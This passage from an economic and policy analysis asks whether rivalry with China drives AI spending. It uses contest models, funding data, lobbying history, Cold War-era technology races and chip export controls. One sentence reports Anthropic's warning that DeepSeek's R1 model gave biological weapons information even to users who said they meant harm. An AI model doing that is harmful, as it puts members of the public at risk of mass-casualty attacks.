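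The part of this argument that relies on stalled technical progress has not held up. In December 2025, Chatham House suggested that language models were reaching a plateau, which might cause investors to lose confidence. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has since risen from about 155 to 174. Weak revenue could still cause a bust, but a halt in technical progress did not cause one in 2026.

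Chinese AI shares fell before American ones in 2026, so the idea that China is better insulated from a crash also looks weaker. State funding can keep a laboratory open after private investors leave, but it did not stop investors from losing confidence in China's listed AI companies.

In an opinion article in The Week, Utkarsha Mahajan, a doctoral student in international studies, expects a bust to hit the United States harder financially than China. But she thinks the American military would keep most of its AI capability because it has spent a decade building AI into its programmes. In her view, China's state-directed capital would limit the financial damage there, but the country's access to advanced chips could get worse if a downturn left fewer and more cautious companies in the world's hardware industry.

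Jainendran concludes from the same danger that the United States should instead sustain the bubble until revenue catches up. He even suggests slowing the release of major AI breakthroughs so that existing data centres can earn back their cost. Under that plan, the United States would keep spending out of fear of China while deliberately slowing the capability growth that the spending was meant to produce.

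## The case that commercial competition matters more than national rivalry

OpenAI competes most directly with Anthropic and Google, which are also American. Some analysts therefore think companies would spend nearly as much without a foreign rival. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the race to AGI is, in practice, between mostly American companies.

Many people who take this view also think talk of a national race is partly a lobbying argument that American companies use to win public money and avoid regulation. Their claim that commercial competition drives spending does not depend on this, since executives might sincerely fear China and still set their budgets by what customers will pay.

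### How much one more rival adds

Economists have a standard model of contests in which everyone pays but only one competitor wins. Gordon Tullock devised it to study how much people spend on seeking favours from government. Suppose that n companies compete for a prize worth V, and that each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. A company that spends x while the others together spend y can expect to gain

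expected gain = V × x / (x + y) − x

It should keep spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when Vy / (x + y)² = 1. If the companies are all alike, y equals (n − 1)x, and each company spends

x = (n − 1)V / n²

| Competitors | Prize | Each spends | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 18.75 | 75 |
| 5 | 100 | 16 | 80 |
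| 4 | 120 | 22.5 | 90 |

Adding a fifth competitor raises total spending from 75 to 80, an increase of less than 7%. The original four cut their combined spending from 75 to 64 because each now has a smaller chance of winning. If those four were American and the newcomer Chinese, American spending would fall.

Rivalry has a much larger effect if it makes winning more valuable, for example because the government buys more from the leading companies. Increasing the prize by a fifth, from 100 to 120, raises four companies' combined spending by a fifth, from 75 to 90.

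The competitors may also value the prize differently. If there are two, and they value it at V1 and V2, competitor 1 spends

V1² × V2 / (V1 + V2)²

Each competitor spends the most when its rival values the prize as much as it does. If both value the prize at 100, each spends 25. If competitor 2 values it at only 25, competitor 2 spends 4 and competitor 1 cuts its spending to 16, which still gives it an 80% chance of winning. Competitor 1 would also spend 16 if competitor 2 valued the prize at 400, because it would have little chance of winning.

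A rival that places little value on winning matters even less when several others who value it highly are already competing. Suppose four companies that each value the prize at $100 are spending a total of $75. A newcomer's first dollar would buy roughly a 1-in-75 chance of winning. If the newcomer values the prize at $25, that chance is worth only about 33 cents, so it stays out and the four companies' spending doesn't change.

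The model leaves out limits on finance. 钛媒体's *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026) reports that cloud orders stretch to 2028, but most hyperscalers are spending more than their operations bring in. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reported that investors had already begun moving away from AI infrastructure companies with debt and slow growth in operating earnings. A company that cannot raise money will spend less than the model predicts, however large the prize. Government loans or guarantees could then affect its spending more than the model implies.

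The model also omits what American and Chinese laboratories learn from each other, so a foreign rival could affect capability growth more than it affects spending.

The model also omits safety. In it, a losing company forfeits only its own money, but a serious AI accident could harm the winner and people who never took part. Competitors who considered that danger would have a reason to slow down.

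### Two different contests

American and Chinese competitors may not want the same prize equally, because their countries want different things from AI. Gray and Gary of CSIS tie America's economic ambitions to the hope that frontier models will soon transform productivity, a hope investors use to justify historic levels of spending. China invests more narrowly in manufacturing and consumer services. Its planners expect models tailored to particular commercial needs to pay off sooner, and they hope to avoid a bubble.

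Chinese policy fits this account. Transformer notes that the AI Plus policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise the country's compute, a step that a serious state programme to build AGI would need.

Gray and Gary doubt that China leads in AI deployment because surveys disagree. In a July 2024 survey by SAS and Coleman Parkes, 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. McKinsey found almost equal use in March 2025, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese people. China clearly leads in factory robots, with about 2 million in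 operation in 2024 compared with 394,000 in the United States, but many factory robots do not need advanced AI.

Companies' goals can also differ from their government's. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they aim to build AGI. They have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu, for example, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones in spring 2026. The CSIS account is good evidence against a race to AGI between the two governments, but weaker evidence that American developers can ignore Chinese ones.

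The United States and China also each get something from the other that they would struggle to replace quickly. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, and 286 Chinese companies have listed their shares on American exchanges.

### Who pays for AI

The US federal government pays for very little of the country's AI spending. It spent about $5.9 billion on AI contracts, grants and similar agreements in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Private investors put about $110 billion into American AI companies that year, so the public share of the combined total was about 5%. If rivalry between states drove AI spending directly, governments should be paying for much of it.

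Even 5% overstates the public share of all AI spending, because the private figure leaves out the data centres that hyperscalers build for themselves. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital expenditure of about $250 billion in 2024. Including that spending would bring the public share below 2%, although not all of it was for AI.

Much of the public money also had little obvious connection to China. The Department of Defense accounted for about $0.7 billion of the $5.9 billion. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services awarded nearly 80% of the grants, and grants made up most of the total. Procurement records leave out classified programmes, so the true military share is probably higher.

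Public purchasing has grown since. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) reports that federal AI contracts passed $7 billion in 2026. Stanford HAI counted $0.7 billion for 2024, though the two may define an AI contract differently. Cloud companies worldwide were selling AI services at a rate of about $220 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, judging by Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

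On those figures, federal contracts equal about 3% of the market for AI cloud services. If they enlarged the prize by 3%, the contest model would predict about 3% more spending, far less than the 20% in the example. This is a rough lower estimate of the effect of rivalry because it leaves out faster permits, lighter regulation and the hope of a government rescue, any of which could be worth more to companies than the contracts.

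The Chinese state pays for a much larger share, and counting its money changes the comparison between the countries:

| Measure | United States ($ billion) | China ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23 to 1 |
| Venture capital for AI, 2025 | 175 | 6 | 29 to 1 |
| Private and state spending combined, recent years | 563 | 165 | 3.4 to 1 |

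The private investment figures come from Stanford HAI. The other two rows come from the Chinese investment bank CICC, as reported in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026). CICC's combined totals cover a loosely defined period, so only the general trend of a narrowing gap is reliable.

It is uncertain how much of China's AI spending comes from companies and how much from the state. Bank of America expected AI capital expenditure of 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) in 2025, according to Fintech News Hong Kong's *China's AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025). Only 172 billion yuan of that, about a quarter, would come from the big internet companies, Tech Wire Asia reported. The government, telecoms operators and special-purpose bonds would provide most of the rest.

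Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* reports a much higher figure from UBS Securities for the leading internet companies, about 400 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2025. Using that figure in Bank of America's total would raise the companies' share to about 45%, though some of the money must have gone on things other than AI.

Company spending has since risen quickly. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent a combined 132 billion yuan in the quarter to June 2026, according to Moody's figures in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* (2026). At that rate they would spend about 530 billion yuan a year, more than the 400 billion a year that the state's planned data-centre programme would cost. Bloomberg (2026) reported in June that the programme would cost 2 trillion yuan over five years. Officials were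 still in early discussions and expected to fund it mainly with government debt and state investment funds.

In *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, also links the growth in Chinese AI investment to data centres that online commerce companies are building. It notes that this investment rose sharply while China's total investment fell. Commercial spending is therefore large even in the country where the state does most to direct the industry.

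Rivalry has nevertheless changed who funds Chinese startups. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018 but only about 20% in 2023, a fall that ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* attributes largely to tensions with the United States. State venture funds became more important. In this case rivalry attracted public money but also drove away private money, so its net effect on spending could have been negative.

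### What companies tell investors

American executives explain their spending to investors mainly by pointing to customer demand. After third-quarter 2026 results, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited enormous demand for AI infrastructure and said the company was working to add capacity. Amazon's Andy Jassy said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers used new capacity almost as fast as it arrived. Both remarks appear in IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026).

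Their sales support them. Over the year to that quarter, revenue grew by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's and 103% at Google's. The operating margin of Google's cloud business also rose from 23.7% to 36.2%. These results suggest that Google is not building data centres mainly for national prestige.

Microsoft's spending also looks commercial. About 75% of its capital expenditure for the quarter went to shorter-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). The Taiwanese news site interprets this as a preference for equipment that brings in revenue quickly.

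Oracle expects its capital expenditure to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it plans to pay for growth without outside money, as 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports. A company spending to keep up with China would find it harder to say when it could cut back.

Executives have reason to emphasise demand to shareholders and China to politicians, so the revenue figures are better evidence than their explanations. But some of that revenue comes from AI developers spending their investors' money, so strong cloud sales do not prove that enough final customers are willing to pay.

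### What companies tell Washington

American companies began using the argument about China soon after Beijing published its 2017 AI plan. That year Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's history of the lobbying.

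Mark Zuckerberg used a similar argument against regulation in 2018. Testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

Defence suppliers wanted contracts, and the head of one, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant all AI spending, CICC's figures show the reverse. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir, which sells data software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

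By 2024, opponents of AI regulation routinely invoked competition with China. California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website to warn that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race.

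OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same national security framing in the submissions from Anthropic and Google.

Companies have used the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales so that the United States can stay ahead, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company uses the race to support a policy it would gain from, so these arguments are probably better evidence of what persuades Washington than of what drives the companies.

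The industry also has more opportunities to make its case. The number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, and Stanford HAI found that industry's share grew from 13% to 37%. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules it thinks would delay AI development too much, is spending millions of dollars on at least 48 congressional races. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave the group $25 million, and Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave $50 million.

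The argument does not always succeed. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, objected that restricting access to the best models would endanger Trump's strategy for winning the race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Transformer is not neutral either. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded two research groups that, by Transformer's own account, helped shape the Biden administration's China policy. The funder had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. Still, critics with different politics share the suspicion. On the left, Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the threat a convenient justification for data centres that most Americans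 do not want nearby. On the right, Joe Grogan, in *Big AI subsidizes the Left*, accepts that Beijing will push hard for dominance but warns Republicans not to let AI companies use patriotic language to protect themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that the threat from DeepSeek is real. OpenAI has told the government that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to compromise critical infrastructure, and that Chinese law requires the company to hand over user data. Anthropic warned that DeepSeek's R1 model gave out information about biological weapons even to users who said they meant harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reports both warnings.

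In a later policy paper, Anthropic makes the broader case that democracies must defend their lead in compute or risk letting authoritarian governments set the rules for AI (summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*). The paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026.

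These dangers could be real and still have little effect on company spending. OpenAI's warning about DeepSeek gives the American government a reason to act, but it does not show that OpenAI would build fewer data centres if DeepSeek disappeared. Huawei's 4% suggests a rival too far behind in hardware to force American companies to spend much more.

A race that began partly as a sales pitch could still become real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the idea that China is racing to build superintelligence comes almost entirely from people connected to the United States. The work also warns that China may feel compelled to race if this idea takes hold. In the two-competitor model, if a rival came to value the prize at 100 instead of 25, it would raise its spending from 4 to 25, and its opponent would go from 16 to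 25.

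## What earlier technology races did to funding and research

Governments have spent heavily on technologies because they feared another country was taking the lead. A Soviet satellite pushed the United States into the space race in 1957, and a Japanese computing project prompted American and European governments to put money into AI in the 1980s. Both races are over, so their records show how long the funding lasted and what research continued after it ended.

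### The space race

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch surprised the American public, though American intelligence agencies had expected one. Two months later, the first American attempt to launch a satellite, on a Vanguard rocket, failed on live television.

In 1958, the United States set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Department of Defense, to develop military uses of space technology, and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which took over civilian work. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) recounts that President Eisenhower kept the effort fairly modest. President John F. Kennedy turned it into a race on 25 May 1961, when he committed the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

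| Year | NASA budget ($ billion, 2025 prices) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 5.5 | 0.16% |
| 1961 | 14.9 | 0.76% |
| 1964 | 70.1 | 3.52% |
| 1966 | 64.9 | 4.41% |
| 1969 | 42.9 | 2.31% |
| 1972 | 29.6 | 1.48% |
| 1975 | 23.0 | 0.98% |
| 1986 | 24.3 | 0.75% |

Rivalry clearly raised funding for the Moon program. No private investor would have paid for a Moon landing, and Congress increased NASA's budget almost fivefold in the three years after Kennedy's speech. Most of the money went to companies. The number of contractor employees working for NASA grew from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,200 to 34,300. Ten contractors received nearly 70% of contract spending in 1965.

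After adjusting for inflation, NASA's budget peaked in 1964. It had fallen 39% by the time astronauts reached the Moon in July 1969, and 67% by 1975. Some of this decline was normal for an engineering project, since NASA had to build its rockets and launch sites before it could use them. But NASA also wanted a permanent space station, bases on the Moon and a mission to Mars, and it won approval only for a scaled-back space shuttle.

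The Cold War lasted another two decades after the 1969 Moon landing, and the Soviet Union kept sending cosmonauts into orbit. But American politicians had funded the space race to close a particular, embarrassing gap, and they lost interest once it had closed. The race still had a lasting effect on NASA's budget, which in 1986 was about 60% higher than in 1961 after inflation, though only a third of its peak.

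Research also declined less than spending did. The government received 21 patents through NASA in 1961 and 256 in 1969, and the yearly number has mostly stayed between 150 and 300 since. Patents are an imperfect measure because NASA could let contractors keep the rights to their inventions, but they suggest some research capacity survived the cuts.

ARPA soon lost most of its space projects to NASA and the armed services and had to find other work. In June 1961 it started a small programme on computers for military command, with a first budget of $5.8 million, partly to use a large computer that the Air Force no longer needed. That programme became the main early sponsor of American AI research, at universities such as MIT and Stanford, and also paid for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

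The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) argues that American computing research depends on a set of offices that carry the legacies of past crises, including Sputnik. An agency created in response to a scare can keep spending for decades after the scare has passed, on work that nobody planned at the time.

### The AI race of the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Until then, Japanese companies had mostly followed American computer designs, and the ministry wanted to get ahead with machines built for AI. Earlier generations of computers had used vacuum tubes, then transistors, then increasingly dense chips. The fifth would use many processors at once to reason with logic.

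The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, a computer given a list of who is whose parent, and the rule that every parent of a parent is a grandparent, can find all the grandparents without further instructions. The planners hoped that fast enough machines of this kind would understand speech, translate languages and give expert advice.

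Western governments took the plan very seriously. In a widely read book of 1983, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. Feigenbaum had also helped to found two companies that sold AI software, so he stood to gain from a national effort, much as technology executives do today. Several governments responded within two years:

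| Programme | Sponsor | Years | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | 1982–1992 | about $400 million |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | United States | 1983–1993 | about $1 billion |
| Alvey | United Kingdom | 1984–1990 | £350 million, including £200 million of public money |
| ESPRIT, first phase | European Community | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ECU, half of it public |

(The ECU was the accounting unit that preceded the euro.)

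The American programme cost about two and a half times as much as the Japanese one that inspired it. Rivalry again raised public funding, and the size of the response depended more on fear of the rival than on the rival's spending.

#### Strategic Computing

DARPA, formerly ARPA, ran the American programme. Its managers already wanted to expand computing research, and Japan's announcement helped them persuade Congress. Under their plan, better chips would make new parallel computers possible, and these would run new AI software for vision, speech and reasoning. That software would run three military demonstrations: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

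The pyramid plan was vulnerable because every layer had to be ready on time. The driverless vehicle could eventually follow roads slowly but struggled on open ground, and the software for reasoning about unfamiliar situations never became reliable. DARPA kept reorganising the work. In *Strategic Computing*, their history of the programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, according to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. After about 1990, what remained of the programme became part of a government-wide initiative on supercomputers and networks, which had little to do with machine intelligence.

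The reviewer nevertheless thinks it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, and several projects support that view. At Carnegie Mellon University, DARPA helped fund a speech recogniser that could understand many speakers and a van that a small neural network learned to steer in the late 1980s. Work on driverless vehicles continued from such beginnings for decades. The programme missed its goal of machine intelligence within ten years, but it trained people and produced methods that later projects used.

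#### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain sent a delegation of officials, academics and business people to Japan in October 1981 to explore working together. It decided instead to fund its own programme, named after John Alvey, the British Telecom executive who chaired the committee that proposed it. The programme brought companies and universities together to work on chips, software engineering, expert systems and how people use computers. It also revived British AI research, which had suffered since a critical official report in 1973 led the government to cut its support.

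Alvey did poorly as an answer to Japan. It produced respectable research and taught companies to work with universities, but it did not make the British computer industry competitive. In 1990, the year the programme ended, the Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

The European Community's ESPRIT programme was broader. It paid half the cost of joint research by companies and universities from different member states, in microelectronics, software, information processing, office systems and factory automation. European officials and companies had started planning it before the Fifth Generation project began, because they were worried about American competitors such as IBM as well as Japanese ones. ESPRIT was therefore only partly a reaction to Japan.

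ESPRIT lasted until 1998, six years after the Japanese project ended. Its funding had become part of the Community's regular research budget, which many companies and universities had an interest in defending. On a smaller scale, the telephone company Ericsson and Sweden's state telecoms agency helped found the Swedish Institute of Computer Science in 1985 in response to the Japanese project. The institute grew to about 200 employees long after that project had ended.

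#### What became of the Japanese project

Japan's researchers built working parallel computers and made advances in languages for programming them. But ordinary computers improved so quickly that the specialised machines had little advantage by the time they were ready, and companies had hardly any use for the software.

In June 1992 the New York Times reported that Japan's Fifth Generation computer project was ending without having met many of its goals or produced technology that the country's computer industry wanted. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said in the report, which San José State University reproduces, that critics had once called his team too reckless and now faulted it for falling short.

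Governments therefore spent well over a billion dollars to keep up with a project that turned out to be no threat. The same could happen again, but this episode is a poor guide to whether it will, because Chinese AI models already compete with American ones for customers.

### The AI winter

A commercial boom ran alongside the public programmes. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applied rules its developers had collected by interviewing specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check that customers' computer orders included the right parts. Many developers wrote these programs in the language Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive computers designed to run it.

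The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become fast enough to run the same programs for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. Expert systems declined more slowly. They worked well on narrow problems but could give absurd answers to unusual cases, and their owners had to keep paying people to revise thousands of rules. Many companies decided the benefits did not justify the cost. The slump in funding and interest that followed became known as an AI winter.

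Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI funding sharply because he thought expert systems were little more than clever programming. He preferred to support parallel computing, which he thought was closer to a breakthrough.

The timing of Schwartz's cuts counts against the claim that rivalry keeps spending from falling too far. When he made them, the Fifth Generation project had five years left to run, and American fear of Japan was as strong as ever. In the same year, President Ronald Reagan imposed tariffs on Japanese electronics, and American chip companies founded Sematech, a research consortium that soon received about $100 million a year from the Department of Defense. Rivalry with Japan did sustain public funding, but for chip manufacturing, where Japanese companies were actually winning.

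Public funding for AI therefore fell at the same time as private funding, largely because officials and customers had both seen that the systems did not do what their makers had promised. A government can steady a technology's funding only if it stays confident when investors do not, and DARPA lost confidence too. This is one case, and the sums were small. Strategic Computing averaged about $100 million a year, so cutting its AI work needed no national debate.

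AI research continued through the winter. Speech recognition researchers, funded partly by DARPA, moved towards statistical methods that learned from recordings. Military planners used DARPA-funded scheduling software to move people and supplies during the Gulf War of 1990–91. DARPA officials later said that the software alone had repaid 30 years of investment in AI, although they had an obvious interest in saying so.

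Rivalry brought more money into AI, but it did not help governments choose the right method. The big national programmes mainly backed logic and hand-written rules, while the research that mattered most for today's AI came mostly from elsewhere. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a way of training neural networks by working out how much each connection contributed to an error. Hinton moved to Toronto the next year with Canadian support, and Yann LeCun developed networks that read handwriting at AT&T's Bell Labs.

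### Does rivalry-driven public money raise private research?

Two case histories cannot show what would have happened without the public money. Economists have tried to measure this more directly, and their results seem at first to conflict.

#### Defence research and private spending

Governments often give research money to industries that are already growing, so a later rise in those industries' private research may have nothing to do with the public money. John Van Reenen, Claudia Steinwender and Enrico Moretti avoided this problem by using defence budgets, which tend to change because of wars and foreign threats. They predicted how much defence research money each industry would receive and used changes in that prediction to estimate the effect of public funding. Their data covered industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and individual companies in France.

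In *The intellectual spoils of war*, Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023) find that a 10% increase in government-funded research and development raises privately funded research in the same industry or company by 5–6%. Economists call this crowding in. The opposite, crowding out, would occur if companies used public money to replace their own, or if the government hired away the scientists they needed.

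Suppose an industry's research receives $10 billion a year in public money and $20 billion in private money. By this estimate, an extra $1 billion from the government would lead companies to add $1–1.2 billion of their own. The extra private research also raised productivity.

Public money in one country also raised private research in the same industry abroad. This supports the idea that rivals spur each other on, although research in an allied country could have the same effect. The evidence suggests that a security scare can increase research well beyond what the government pays for.

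#### Space spending and local growth

Kantor and Whalley studied whether NASA's spending made American industry grow. They faced a similar problem, because NASA deliberately hired the companies that were already best at the work. So they identified which places had suitable skills before the race began, without relying on NASA's choices.

Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology after 1958. They used a computer to compare the scientific terms in those reports with the text of American patents from before 1958. They classed an industry in a county as highly capable if its patents closely matched what the Soviet Union later needed for space. They then followed 19 industries in 86 mostly urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

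In simplified form, their estimate is

effect = (growth of capable space industries − growth of other space industries) − (growth of capable non-space industries − growth of other non-space industries)

The space industries were transport equipment (including aircraft) and electronics. Suppose these industries grew by 90% in places where they were highly capable and by 40% elsewhere, a difference of 50 percentage points. If non-space industries grew by 20% and 10% in the same places, a difference of 10 points, the estimated effect of the space race would be 50 minus 10, or 40 points. Subtracting the second difference removes any general advantage of places with inventive companies.

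Kantor and Whalley's *Technological spillovers* (American Economic Association, 2025) found that employment, output and capital in the industries that benefited grew by about 35–50% relative to other industries. But it found no sign that other industries in the same county, or neighbouring counties, gained from the new technology. The favoured companies grew without becoming much more productive, and the effects were not noticeably larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s.

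In the American Economic Review, Kantor and Whalley (2025) estimate that each dollar of NASA spending added only about 30 cents to local output, compared with the 60–80 cents that Florida State University (2026) gives as typical for government spending. Their abstract describes "only modest" economic effects. Their 2023 draft had put the gain at $1.60 per dollar, close to other estimates for government spending at the time. The drop shows how sensitive such estimates can be, though Kantor and Whalley didn't find the large technological benefits that people often credit to Apollo in either version.

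The method may also miss some benefits because it covers only manufacturing and leaves out NASA's spending at universities and in its own laboratories, as well as any technology that spread abroad. Better software or satellite services, for example, could have helped the rest of the economy without appearing in the results.

#### Reconciling the results

The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Van Reenen and his colleagues mainly ask whether companies do more research when governments fund more of it, while Kantor and Whalley ask whether a crash programme makes the surrounding economy richer.

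The kind of research matters too. Kantor describes the Moon programme as an engineering feat that sped up existing ideas and added little new basic knowledge. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) find much larger benefits from non-defence research in general, based on changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War. They estimate a return of 140–210% and credit government-funded research with a fifth of the growth in business productivity over the period. The estimated return is an average across very different programmes, so one of them could still have had a poor result.

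Developing existing ideas faster may be enough to improve AI capability. Apollo did little for the wider economy by Kantor and Whalley's measure, but it put people on the Moon on schedule. A state-funded AI programme could likewise produce better models without paying for itself. Sustaining the funding after the first clear victory or disappointment would be harder.

### Where the comparison with today fails

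Taxpayers funded nearly all of the space race and much of the 1980s AI race. Today's AI has large commercial revenue, and the American government provides at most about 5% of the country's AI spending. If the rivalry with China faded as the space race did, American AI would directly lose only a small share of its funding, and companies with paying customers would still have a reason to build it.

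The same difference makes a government rescue harder. NASA at its peak cost a little over 0.7% of American GDP, and voters tolerated that for only a few years. The AI build-out costs 3.6%, so a government program on the scale of Apollo would replace only about a fifth of the present investment.

Applying the crowding-in estimate directly to AI would also be a mistake. Private investors put almost 19 times as much into American AI companies in 2024 as the government spent on AI. If private investment responded as private research did in the study, a 10% rise in public money would bring in about ten private dollars for every extra public one, which is hard to believe. The estimate comes from industries in which governments often paid for a substantial part of the research, so it is weak evidence about AI, where they pay for so little.

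The 1980s resemble the current AI race more closely than Apollo does, because there was already a commercial AI market. But expert systems had stopped improving much by the time customers gave up on them, whereas the best AI models were still improving quickly in late 2026. Technical disappointment set off the last AI winter, and a new one would probably need a different cause, such as customers finding the models impressive but not worth the price.

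The AI race also has no agreed finish line. Everyone could see when Americans had reached the Moon, and Congress could then spend the money on other things. No single test would settle which country leads in AI, since China could be ahead in factories while the United States has the best models. Fear of falling behind could therefore last longer than it did in the 1960s, although the record of Strategic Computing suggests that officials may stop funding a technology before anyone wins.

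## Whether chip export controls slow AI progress or redirect it

Governments competed in the space race and the AI race of the 1980s mainly by spending more at home. The United States is now also trying to hold China back by keeping the best AI chips from Chinese developers. Supporters of these export controls think they have left China short of compute. Critics think the main effect has been to make Chinese companies learn to manage with less and build their own chips.

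### What the controls cover

The controls apply to finished chips, to the machines and parts used to make them, and, since November 2026, to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. The first of these rules, issued on 7 October 2022, aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips of military importance.

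The current rules rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Chips above a set TPP need an export licence, and for years the US government refused nearly all such licences for China.

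A fixed threshold gives manufacturers a reason to design chips that fall just below it. The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which was essentially an H100 that exchanged data more slowly. New rules in October 2023 removed the data-exchange criterion and ended those sales. National Law Review (2023) dates the new chip rule to 16 November of that year. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computed slowly enough to be allowed under the new rules.

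| Nvidia chip | TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | barred since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800, with slower links | allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | stopped in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | about 15,800, with more memory | possible under licence since early 2026 |
| Blackwell series | much higher | barred |

The controls on chipmaking work more slowly but may matter more, because they limit how many chips China can make. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which cannot be sold to China. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to more equipment and software and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes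 that the changes also covered more goods made outside the United States. On the same day the bureau added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

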